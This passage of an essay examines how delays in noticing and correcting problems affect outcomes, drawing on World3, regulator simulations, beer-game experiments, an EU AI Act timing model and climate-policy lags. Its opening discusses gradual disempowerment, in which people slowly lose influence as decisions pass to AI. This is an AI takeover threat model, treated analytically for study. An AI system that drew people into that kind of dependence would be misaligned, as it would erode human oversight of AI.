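
*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* applies a similar idea to government. Visible emergencies attract money and attention, so agencies that work on prevention lose their experts. Officials then delegate more decisions to AI because fewer people are left who can make them. This adds to the account by Kulveit and colleagues, because the experts who leave are often the ones who would have noticed a slow change. The observation lag could therefore grow while government becomes less able to correct the change.

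The paper's model assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their decision-making capacity a year if they delegate everything, and another 9 per cent if they leave the capacity unused. In the model, they pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, though other rates give anything from 8 to 50 years. Formal ways to contest AI decisions delay that point by about seven years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it by about twenty.

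These dates deserve little weight. The equation for capacity has no term for rebuilding it, so the model assumes from the start that lost capacity can't be recovered. The paper also checks its argument against US budget data, but it treats $150 billion of prevention spending in 2007 as about 86 per cent of the federal budget, which was more than $2 trillion. The mechanism is still plausible without the numbers, and the paper suggests useful signs to watch for, such as experts leaving prevention agencies sooner and people challenging AI recommendations less often.

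### Would people react sooner?

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the people who would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were. The paper also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, so people would be unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once. Fear of powerful AI could also provoke a strong response before people lose influence, which would be a kind of feedforward.

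To allow for this in the illustration, suppose resistance is weak while few people have lost anything, strongest at a loss of 50 per cent, and weak again once people have little leverage left. Its strength is then 4k·x(1−x) instead of k(1−x), with k still twice r. If people react without delay, the loss stops growing at about 15 per cent. There is still a point of no return at about 85 per cent, but society reaches it only if resistance comes very late. This result is much more hopeful, entirely because of the assumption that people get angry before they become powerless.

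The anger has some historical support. In the forum exchange, Kulveit gave the British monarch as an example of someone who has kept formal power but lost real power. Another commenter pointed out that this was hardly a quiet change, since it involved rebellions, a revolution and the execution of Charles I. The kings still lost their power, even though they resisted.

It is less clear that resistance would succeed. *Why do we need social singularity?* acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. It also warns of survivorship bias in the record of societies that corrected themselves in time. Workers in these precedents also had bargaining power because their employers still needed them. Mill owners needed workers even after they bought power looms, and Hollywood studios needed writers. If Kulveit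 and colleagues are right, future strikers would have less to bargain with.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can leave the problem until later, because a gradual change gives them time to understand it and AI could help them respond. This is reasonable if they notice the loss early. In the first version of the illustration, where the loss doubles every year, an alarm at 5 per cent leaves more than three years to get a correction working, while an alarm at 40 per cent leaves about four months.

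## Simulation models of societies and slow regulators

A simulation can follow many quantities, with a separate delay on each link between them, whereas the equations so far follow only one or two. The best-known example is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. Its method came partly from engineering. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who designed the modelling scheme, had started out in automatic control.

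### World3: growth that meets its limits late

World3 runs from 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single region with five linked parts: population, capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two positive feedback loops drive growth, one through births and the other through the reinvestment of industrial output. Hunger, pollution and the rising cost of extracting resources counteract this growth.

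The negative feedbacks that regulate population and pollution act after long delays. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some carcinogens take twenty years to make people ill. After incomes rise, families may need a generation or two to adjust how many children they want. A separate model of DDT, described in the Club of Rome report, shows the effect of a single delay. If the world had begun phasing out the pesticide in 1970 and stopped using it by 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995.

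The model's "standard run" assumes that people go on behaving as they did before 1970. Industry grows until it needs an enormous flow of resources. As mines run down, extracting the same amount takes more capital, until investment can no longer replace worn-out machines. Industry then collapses, and so do the farms that depend on it for fertiliser and energy. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and health care run short. If the world starts with twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead.

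The MIT team thought that technology could not control most of these delays, and they tested earlier action instead of shorter delays. In one pair of runs, the world adopts smaller families, a limit on industrial growth, recycling and pollution control in either 1975 or 2000. The world that waits until 2000 uses about as many resources during those 25 years as the world that acts in 1975 uses in 125 years. In a similar comparison that Meadows and colleagues ran for the thirty-year update, starting in 1982 instead of 2002 let population level off at just above six billion instead of eight, with much less pollution.

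Shortening the delay between pollution and visible harm would reduce how much emissions grow before anyone sees the damage. Suppose pollution grows as fast as world industrial output did. Annual emissions would roughly double during a 20-year delay, compared with the rise of a fifth calculated earlier for a five-year delay.

Shorter delays would help less in the standard run, because that run depletes a fixed stock. In another run, the MIT team stopped population growth in 1975 and industrial capital growth in 1985. This prevented the sudden collapse, but resource shortages still eventually reduced industrial output.

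World3 also has no governments that notice a problem and respond. The modellers introduce each policy by hand, on a date they choose. The 1972 report argues that institutions change slowly, and almost always in response to a need rather than in anticipation of one, but this argument is not part of the model. World3 is therefore evidence about lags in ecosystems, populations and industry, and only indirectly about lags in politics.

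### Criticism and fifty years of data

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main objections to World3. The economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that the method took measurements without data. Others showed that the results were sensitive to the model's starting numbers. Many economists also thought that World3 underestimated human ingenuity and markets. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anybody who finds a substitute. Prices are therefore a fast negative feedback loop that may work long before a government acts.

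Meadows and colleagues reply that markets in World3 already allocate investment almost without delay, and that technology requires capital, energy and labour. In one of the 1972 runs, growth still ends before 2100 despite abundant energy, recycling, doubled crop yields, perfect birth control and a three-quarters cut in pollution per unit of output. This is a reasonable answer to people who think any one invention would be enough, but it is less convincing against those who expect a long series of inventions, because the modellers decided how many there would be and how well they would work.

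Half a century of data fits a simulated future with a collapse about as well as one without. Graham Turner's *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with a later version of the model in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), and the best matches were a run with doubled resources and one with exceptionally rapid technological progress. Herrington (2022) explains in *The Limits to Growth model* that pollution causes a collapse in the doubled-resources run, while rising costs in the high-technology run eventually cause declines but no collapse.

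Nebel and colleagues used an algorithm to adjust the model's parameters to match eight sets of data as closely as possible. This reduced the overall mismatch by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. The adjusted model still showed overshoot and collapse, with the collapse starting between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to 116, and the time needed to develop urban and industrial land shrank from ten years to about six months. The share of working-age people in the labour force was 102 per cent. The algorithm seems to have used some parameters to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. It also shortened the delay in noticing food shortages from two years to about seven months. But because it changed many other things at once, we can't tell from the persistence of the collapse whether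 faster correction would help.

There is already some evidence against the timing. The blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the recalibrated curve for industrial output with world production of motor vehicles. The curve shows a large slump by 2025, but vehicle production since 2023 has not followed it. One industry is a weak test, and Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the dates.

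### A regulator that acts on old information

Itkin models what World3 leaves out, an authority that watches a population and punishes behaviour it dislikes. Let x be the share of agents who behave "radically", meaning that they pursue their own advantage in ways the authority wants to suppress. Radical behaviour brings an extra benefit a, and being punished costs C. With τ for the delay, as before,

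dx/dt = x(1−x)·[a − C·p(x(t−τ))]

Here p is the probability of punishment, which depends on the share of radicals one delay ago. It follows an S-shaped curve around a threshold, and the sharpness s sets how steep the curve is. With a low s, punishment gradually becomes more likely as radicals become more common, whereas with a high s the authority tolerates radicals up to the threshold and then cracks down.

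The population is in balance at a share x\* where the expected punishment exactly cancels the benefit. Close to that balance, the equation behaves like the simple corrective loop in the section on control theory, with a gain of s·a·x\*(1−x\*)(1−a/C). The critical delay is π/2 divided by the gain:

critical delay = π / [2·s·a·x\*(1−x\*)(1−a/C)]

A sharper response therefore lowers the critical delay. In Itkin's numerical example, with a = 2, C = 7 and a threshold of 0.72, a sharpness of 10 gives a critical delay of 0.47 time units. Putting other sharpness values into the formula gives 0.88 for a sharpness of 5 and 0.25 for a sharpness of 20.

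A sharper response magnifies the effect of outdated information. Near the balance, each extra percentage point of radicals raises the probability of punishment by about two points at a sharpness of 10 and about four at 20. If the radicals have already changed their behaviour by the time the authority responds, the unnecessary punishment is therefore also twice as large at 20. A law that does nothing until a threshold is reached and then imposes a ban would be a very sharp response.

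Itkin then built a simulation with 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chooses between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. The authority sees the average level of activity after a delay of some steps and uses it to set the risk of punishment. Fixed-policy agents choose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents have no memory and become radical whenever the alarm is low. Learning agents continually update their estimates of how well each choice has turned out, including past punishments. The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway".

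| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" if the share of radicals exceeds 40 per cent at any point in its second half, so even a brief peak qualifies. Averaged over that half, the share did not pass 30 per cent in any of these runs. The radicals surge, the authority cracks down, the radicals retreat, and the cycle repeats within limits.

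Reactive agents cause this cycle because they all become radical at once when the alarm falls, and punishment arrives only after the surge is well under way. Instability appears abruptly as the delay grows, with 90 per cent of their runs stable at a delay of two steps and 62 per cent in runaway at three. Learning agents are slower to become radical when the alarm falls because they have been punished before. Fixed-policy agents ignore the authority, so there is no feedback loop to become unstable, but regulation also has no effect on them.

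Sharpness also mattered in the simulation. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway occurred in 16 per cent of runs at a sharpness of 3 and 64 per cent at a sharpness of 40. When Itkin let the authority learn, still with delayed information, runaway fell from 32 to 20 per cent of runs and milder oscillation rose from 32 to 40 per cent, but there were so few runs that these changes could be due to chance.

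The swings are limited partly because Itkin's equation assumes that punishment is equally severe however many radicals there are, and that the authority never loses its power to impose it. If the radicals could use their numbers to push the severity of punishment, C, below the benefit, a, even certain punishment would no longer outweigh the benefit. The share of radicals would then climb towards 100 per cent whatever the delay, which would be much closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

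### Late and mistaken at the same time

Real regulators also misjudge what they see. Itkin's companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), adds this to the simulation by giving the authority an unreliable classifier, like the filters online platforms use to find dangerous posts. Itkin combined seven delays with four levels and kinds of error, for 1,400 runs.

The classifier's errors made no difference to stability. Runaway occurred in 6 per cent of runs at delays of up to four steps, 16 per cent at six and 30 per cent at eight, whether the classifier was perfect or poor. Delay made little difference to the harm from errors, which Itkin measures with a score that counts missed dangers, wrongly suppressed useful activity and the cost of enforcement, with special attention to users who connect separate communities. A classifier that often raised false alarms roughly doubled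 the score, from 0.043 to 0.092, and the increase was about the same at every delay.

If this held generally, a government could not make up for poor information by acting faster, or for slowness by collecting better data. But the separation is partly built into the model. The classifier's mistakes affect which agents the authority targets, while the alarm that sets the overall level of punishment depends on the agents' true behaviour. A regulator that misjudged individual cases would probably also misjudge how common the problem was, so its errors would enter the same feedback loop as the delay. For a problem that grows by itself, the control theory above gives a clear reason to expect errors and delay to compound, because forecasting over a longer delay magnifies measurement errors more.

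### A model fitted to the EU AI Act

Itkin measures delays in simulation steps, which do not correspond to months or years. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) uses real dates. One S-shaped curve represents the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and another represents how far the law covers it. Kim adds up the gap between the curves for as long as the technology is ahead, and calls the total the social burden.

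The legal curve depends on its start, L, and its rollout time, D. L is 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's launch until the EU's AI Act entered into force. D is the time coverage takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, which Kim sets at two years. Starting a year earlier reduced the burden by 64 per cent, while halving the rollout to one year reduced it by 30 per cent.

Kim concludes that timing matters about twice as much as efficient enforcement. Most of this result follows from how the curve is defined. Coverage reaches its midpoint at L + D/2, so cutting a year from the delay before the start (L) moves the midpoint by a full year, while cutting a year from the rollout (D) moves it by six months. Any technology that spread well before the law would give roughly the same ratio.

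The rollout is now due to end in December 2027, which makes D about 3.34 years. The right-hand column below shows the results of Kim's model recalculated with that figure. A burden of 1.5 is equivalent to a year and a half in which the technology had spread completely and no law covered it.

| | Two-year rollout | Rollout ending December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of legal coverage | August 2025 | April 2026 |
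| Total burden | 1.51 | 2.19 |
| Reduction from starting a year earlier | 64% | 45% |
| Reduction from halving the rollout | 30% | 38% |

The postponement moves the midpoint by eight months and increases the burden by about 45 per cent. It also weakens Kim's main conclusion, because halving a longer rollout now helps almost as much as starting a year earlier. Saving a year at the start still helps about as much as saving two years in the rollout, but governments may find it easier to shorten a long rollout than to begin legislating before most people have noticed the problem.

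A more basic limitation is that the law in this model has no effect on the technology. The AI curve would be the same if the Act had never passed. Because the model has no corrective loop, it cannot overshoot or oscillate, and it has no critical delay. It can therefore be used to measure how late the law is, but not to study the effects of that lateness.

The model also gives an early law full credit regardless of its quality. Kim suggests that governments issue guidelines quickly instead of waiting for a perfect law. This may be good advice, but the model could not have shown it to be bad, since a hasty rule that people ignored would still count as coverage. And the model assumes that AI's influence on society spreads as fast as the computing power used in training grows, which would make the spread 90 per cent complete by mid-2025. After that, the law in the model is catching up with a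 technology that has almost stopped spreading.

### How far to trust chosen numbers

Models like these are useful for showing that an effect is possible. Itkin's equation shows that delay alone can destabilise a population that would otherwise settle, without any outside shock or conspiracy among the agents. Delay does not always have this effect, however. Itkin cites 2012 work by Ryota Iijima on a class of related models in which the balance stays stable however long the delay is.

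Reactive agents remained the least stable group when Itkin raised the threshold for runaway from 30 to 50 per cent, although their runaway rate at a delay of 20 steps fell from 100 to 64 per cent. A more densely connected network gave the same ranking. Since the ranking held when these modelling choices changed, it seems reasonable to believe it within this family of models and to ignore the exact percentages.

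A usable deadline requires a model fitted to the particular system. Itkin mentions one by Truong and colleagues (2025), a calibrated simulation of illegal content on social media in which moderation had almost no effect once removal took longer than about two weeks. A platform could check such a figure against its own records.

World3, Itkin's models and Kim's models offer nothing comparable for human influence, and the earlier illustration of a weakening corrector used invented numbers. Much would depend on whether people facing a delay behave more like Itkin's reactive agents or like the ones that learn, and experiments can test this.

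## Laboratory experiments: how people manage systems with delays

Most people who manage a delayed system for the first time respond to what they can see now and give too little weight to the delayed effects of what they have already done. In this they resemble Itkin's reactive agents more than the agents that learn. Much of the evidence comes from the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester devised in the late 1950s.

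### The beer game

Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week customers order beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to come down, so a player waits at least four weeks for a delivery (three at the factory), and longer if the supplier has run out. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case on back order costs a dollar. The players try to keep the team's total cost down, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

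Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game.

John Sterman of MIT's management school collected records of 48 games played by students and executives, and analysed the 11 with reliable bookkeeping in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). The average team had costs of $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost $204, using only the information the players had. Teams in the excluded games tended to do slightly worse, so the comparison probably makes players look better than they were.

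All the teams oscillated. Stocks ran down, so players ordered more, and backlogs grew to an average of 35 cases. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases. The swings were larger further up the chain. Customers raised their orders by 4 cases a week, but at the peak factories had raised theirs by an average of 28.

### Forgetting what is already on the way

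Sterman found that a short formula described most players well:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Orders can't fall below zero. The gain, α, is the share of a shortfall that the player orders each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. Across the 44 players, the formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in orders on average. The average α was 0.26 and the average β was 0.34, so a typical player with 30 cases on the way ordered as if only about 10 were coming. Just five players took more than two-thirds of the beer on order into account.

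Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived and the diner is still hungry. One factory player ignored orders already placed (β = 0) and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week (α = 0.65). The player did this for three weeks before any of it arrived, ordering nearly twice what was missing. Another factory player received orders from the distributor that varied even more, but counted everything on order and placed orders that varied less than the distributor's.

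The best settings were 1 for both numbers, meaning that a player should order the whole shortfall at once and not reorder beer that is already on its way. Counting the beer on order works much like the Smith predictor described earlier. This result also qualifies the advice to correct gradually, because a strong response to a late signal is much less dangerous if the corrector accounts for the responses already under way.

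A single player with the average settings would do little harm. Suppose the player is 10 cases short, demand is steady and the supplier always delivers in four weeks. With an α of 0.26 and a β of 0.34, the player would build up a surplus of less than two cases before the stock settled. Problems arise when four such players form a supply chain, because each one mistakes the next player's overordering for real demand and adds to it, and the delays lengthen as suppliers run out of stock. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (2015), Sterman gave four simulated players the average settings, added a little random variation, and challenged readers to distinguish the result from four real games.

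After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a rise to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week, followed by a fall. Some refused to believe the real figures when they saw them. Many had blamed the customers for the swings and thought better demand forecasts would have helped. Sterman calls such errors misperceptions of feedback, a term that covers both overlooking corrections under way and failing to see how one's own decisions change the situation. People who make the second error have little reason to fix the first, because they think the problem came from outside.

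### Removing the excuses

The unexpected rise in demand might explain the players' mistakes, so Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran the game without that surprise. They told 44 business students that weekly demand would be a random number from 0 to 8, with each equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout. In theory, the players then had no reason to order more erratically than their customers did. But orders became more variable at 82 per cent of the steps up the chain. All 44 players gave beer on order less weight than beer in stock, on average about an eighth as much.

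A second group of 44 students could also see everyone's current stock on a chart. The table shows the variance of orders, a measure of how widely they swung.

| Role | Demand known | Demand known and stocks visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | −6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | −9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | −52% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | −37% |

The chart helped the players furthest from the customers. Croson and Donohue think the distributors and manufacturers used it to anticipate their customers' orders. But 42 of the 44 players still undercounted the beer on order, so better information seems to have limited the damage from that error without correcting it.

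Poor results in the beer game might also be due to the three other players and the time pressure. Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989) describes an experiment without either. Each of 49 people played alone, with complete information on the screen and as long as they liked to decide. They controlled investment in the industry that makes capital goods such as machinery. To expand, this industry has to order machinery from itself, so new investment at first makes the shortage worse. This positive feedback makes the task closer than the beer game to correcting a problem that grows by itself.

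Outside orders rose once, from 450 to 500 units. The best response would have restored balance within five periods, but only four people managed it within 36 periods. The average mismatch between supply and demand was 31 times the best achievable, or about 23 times without one extreme result. The participants included economists, company presidents and students who had studied control theory, and even the best scored four times worse than the optimum.

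### Fishing fleets and blood alcohol

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), the Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes tested whether people overfish even without competitors. He gave each of 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, sole control of a simulated fish stock. This ruled out the usual explanation for overfishing, which is that fish belong to nobody, so each boat owner gains by catching them before somebody else does. The participants still built fleets that were on average 60 per cent too large, and they reduced the fish to 15 per cent below the best level.

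*The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) reports that the participants included boat owners, regulators and fisheries researchers. When they should have stopped buying boats, profits were high and still rising, and information about the growth of the fish stock was uncertain. Boats also last a long time, so an owner who notices the decline and stops buying still has too many boats.

Moxnes also describes a 2009 simulator experiment in which he and a colleague, Jensen, asked high school students to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre. On average they overshot this goal by 86 per cent, which would put them at about 1.5. Alcohol spends time in the stomach before it reaches the blood, and the students could not see how much was there. They seem to have decided how much to drink by comparing their current blood level with the goal. This rule fitted their behaviour whether the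 delay was short or long, which suggests they made little allowance for it.

### Misreading stocks and flows

People in these experiments acted too much, but a related mistake can lead them to act too late. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney gave 225 graduate students at MIT a puzzle about a factory. Orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week, but production takes four weeks to respond. During those weeks the factory ships 4,000 more units than it makes, so it then has to make more than 11,000 a week for a while to rebuild its stock. Only 44 per cent of the students drew production rising above orders, and 89 per cent drew a path that never properly replaced the missing units.

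The puzzle also shows why political swings can be misread. If a late response has let a backlog build up, the right correction is temporarily larger than the one needed in the long run, and an observer might mistake it for overcorrection. For example, insurers that have wrongly refused claims for years will need extra staff to review them, and can later reduce their staff.

People make the same mistake about the atmosphere, where emissions add to the stock of carbon dioxide and natural processes remove it. In a 2007 study, Sterman and Booth Sweeney found that educated adults' ideas about climate change violated the conservation of matter. Moxnes summarises the broader research as showing that most people seem to assume the amount in the atmosphere rises and falls immediately, in proportion to emissions. After a cut in emissions, the amount actually keeps rising, but more slowly, until emissions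 fall below what natural processes remove.

Someone who believes that cutting emissions would quickly lower the greenhouse gas concentration can reasonably wait until serious harm appears. Moxnes thinks this belief helps explain why some people accept climate science but still vote to "wait and see". But voters may also want to wait because cuts are expensive or they hope for better technology, and a drawing exercise can't measure how much each reason matters. People could make the same mistake about AI. If a law halved the rate at which firms replace human decision-makers with AI, the total number of people replaced would still rise.

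### How much practice, information and training help

People do learn to handle some delays. Sterman points out that few adults scald themselves in their own shower, because the result comes quickly, it hurts, and they know they caused it. In business and government, results often appear only after the manager or minister responsible has left the job. According to Moxnes, people are slow to learn even from heavy drinking, because those who don't know that the stomach delays alcohol's effects blame their mood or the type of drink.

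Professionals did a little better than students in an informal test by Croson and Donohue. Of the 16 members of a logistics association with usable results, 15 undercounted the beer on order. But the variance of their orders grew by 55 per cent between wholesaler and distributor, compared with 111 per cent among students. Many of the professionals already knew the game, so the difference may not reflect what they had learned at work.

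The MIT students' results suggest that general technical education is not enough. Drawing their attention to the stock did not help either. When Sterman and Booth Sweeney asked students to draw the factory's inventory as well as its production, only 23 per cent correctly drew production overshooting orders, compared with 63 per cent of those who drew production alone. Moxnes reports that the mistaken idea about carbon dioxide is also hard to correct by explanation.

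The experiments show what people need to learn more clearly than how to teach it. When Sterman replaced the beer game's players with formulas fitted to their own decisions, costs fell by about 5 per cent, because the formulas were more consistent than the people. Better settings in the same formula would have cut costs by 90 per cent. Players mainly needed to take into account what they had already ordered, rather than find a cleverer strategy or forecast customer demand.

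### Language models in the beer game

AI systems can now beat students at managing a simulated supply chain. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles and compared their results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Earlier models ran up about twice the costs of the student teams. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77 per cent lower, in both cases without special training or outside help. Much stronger models now exist, so these results probably understate what AI can do.

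But the models were erratic. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but the worst game cost 8,644. Taking a majority vote over as many as 100 answers for each order did not make Qwen-3's play steadier, because the errors were systematic. Long and colleagues mention that models overreacted to backlogs and neglected stock on order, as the students did in the earlier experiments. Showing models the stock on order helped little and often made the swings worse.

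Two other remedies worked better. A fixed budget, which stopped a model from placing huge orders in a shortage, cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent. Training one shared Qwen-3 model on thousands of simulated decisions from all four roles cut its average cost by 40 per cent and the cost of its worst game by more than half. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the extreme orders remained. This suggests that correctors learn more from experience that includes what happens elsewhere in the system.

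The models can score well without being good substitutes for human players. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tried to reproduce Croson and Donohue's finding that making stocks visible reduces the swings. Only 2 of 11 older models, none of them designed for extended reasoning, showed the effect.

### From players to legislatures

Sterman points out that managers don't forget they have goods on order, and a legislature is similarly unlikely to forget a law it has just passed. But a firm may not know how much all the other firms have ordered. When prices are high, every firm builds a new plant, and the plants all open at once. Regulators could do the same after an AI scandal. A data regulator, a consumer agency and several courts might each respond sensibly without allowing for what the others had started.

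Real economies show a pattern like the one in the game, but this is weak evidence that managers make the players' mistake. Sterman calculates that the growth rate of American materials production varies about one and a half times as much as that of consumer goods. But firms also have rational reasons to order erratically. They get discounts for buying in bulk, and in a shortage they ask for extra because suppliers ration what they have.

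Legislators face two difficulties that the players do not. A player who orders ten cases of beer knows that ten will arrive, but nobody knows in advance how much a new law will change. A parliament could therefore list every measure under way and still be unable to add up their effects. It also has no agreed target to compare those effects with.

On the other hand, legislatures have expert staff, and they can commission models and hold debates. None of the people in these experiments had a model of the system to consult, and the beer game's players were not allowed to speak. So we can't tell from these experiments how well a committee with good advisers would do. The results suggest that it would need the advice, since neither intelligence nor experience in the field protected people from these errors.

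Disagreement also makes legislatures slow to act, since a law needs a majority, whereas a player in the beer game can place a new order every week. This lowers the gain and probably makes wild swings less common than in the game, but it may make the carbon mistake more harmful. A legislature that believes it can reverse a change quickly will wait until the harm is obvious. If the harm then keeps growing while the first law takes effect, legislators may add the beer game's mistake by concluding that the law has failed and passing a second.

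## The historical record: climate policy

Climate policy is the best-documented case of a political correction that came decades late. Unlike the beer game's players, governments have had plenty of expert advice. They have also had a reliable number to watch, because scientists have measured atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously since 1958.

### Dating the lags

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The panel thought the oceans would delay the warming by absorbing heat. The foreword to its report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Nine years later, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science.

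The table shows fossil emissions and carbon dioxide concentration at the main dates since then. The last row is a projection from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), and the earlier figures are rounded.

| Year | Event | Fossil CO2 emissions (billion tonnes) | CO2 in the air (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 | 337 |
| 1988 | Governments create the IPCC | 22 | 351 |
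| 1992 | UN climate convention | 23 | 356 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 | 363 |
| 2005 | Kyoto enters into force; EU carbon market opens | 30 | 379 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 36 | 400 |
| 2026 | Latest projection | 38.2 | 427.7 |

Before industrialisation, the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide was about 278 parts per million. People have added about three-fifths of today's excess over that level since the Charney report, and almost half since the 1992 convention.

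The decision lag depends on what counts as a decision. In the 1992 convention, governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but did not bind themselves to cut emissions by any particular amount. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialised countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement, adopted 36 years after the Charney report, aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Nearly every country made a pledge under it, but each country chooses its own pledge.

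Implementation took anything from no time to decades. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, before there was any treaty to implement. Kyoto's first targets covered 2008 to 2012, starting eleven years after governments had agreed on them. China opened its national carbon market in 2021. The four lags overlapped because some countries were enforcing rules while others were still debating whether to have any, so we can't add the lags up as in the insurance example.

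The effect lag has a physical minimum. Moxnes describes the climate problem as two slow stocks, the world's productive capital and the greenhouse gases in the air, with a combined lifetime of probably close to a hundred years. A coal plant often runs for forty years, so existing plants can keep emitting long after a government bans new ones. Some of the carbon dioxide that people emit this year will still be in the air in a thousand years.

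Scientists expect temperatures to stop rising at roughly the time when carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much as they emit. In the most ambitious scenario that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) still considers possible, emissions reach net zero around 2050, 71 years after the Charney report. Temperatures would then stay high unless people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Sea levels would keep rising for centuries, because the deep ocean warms slowly and ice sheets take a long time to melt.

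### Where things stand in 2026

UNEP measures the difference between what countries have pledged and what their temperature goal requires. Its October 2026 assessment, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that warming can no longer be kept to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. At best, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, with only about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

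To follow that path, the world would have to cut its greenhouse gas emissions, which were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, by 45 per cent by 2035, or 5.7 per cent a year. Fossil emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy, and the world would need slightly larger cuts every year for a decade. Current pledges would reduce emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, or less than 2 per cent a year.

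Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully meeting countries' pledges would lead to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), a news report on the UNEP assessment. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a similar 2.7°C for current policies. It projects that long-term warming, which was about 1.3°C in 2024, will pass 1.5°C around 2030. The World Meteorological Organization put the single year 2024 at about 1.55°C, but the Paris goal refers to an average over decades.

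UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at today's level add around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and about 0.1°C to peak warming, or about 0.02°C per year of delay. Because emissions are now almost flat, the damage grows roughly in proportion to the delay. In the insurance example, by contrast, the last year of delay added as many automated decisions as all the earlier years together. But delay also makes the required emissions cuts steeper. Meeting the old goal of 1.5°C with almost no overshoot would have required cuts of 5.0 per cent a year from 2019, whereas the less ambitious path now requires 5.7 per cent a year.

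Emissions have overshot a limit, but they have not oscillated around it. No government has cut emissions so hard that it later needed to raise them, and the rollbacks that Climate Action Tracker reports in the United States, Canada and New Zealand began while emissions were still far too high. Climate policy is therefore evidence that a correction can be both too late and too weak, but it provides little evidence about whether late corrections tend to overcorrect.

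The overshoot may also be hard to undo. UNEP's lowest scenario requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Apart from planting forests, all the removal methods now in use each year offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. An earlier UNEP report, summarised by Argus Media, found that even optimistic growth in removal would lower temperatures by at most a few tenths of a degree this century. Removal could help bring warming back below 1.5°C by 2100 only if the peak stayed well below 2°C. The point of no return for getting back to 1.5°C this century is therefore somewhere below 2°C, and current policies would take warming well past it. Some ice sheets and forests may also have thresholds, although by the inverse-square law they might survive a small, brief overshoot.

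### Why it took so long

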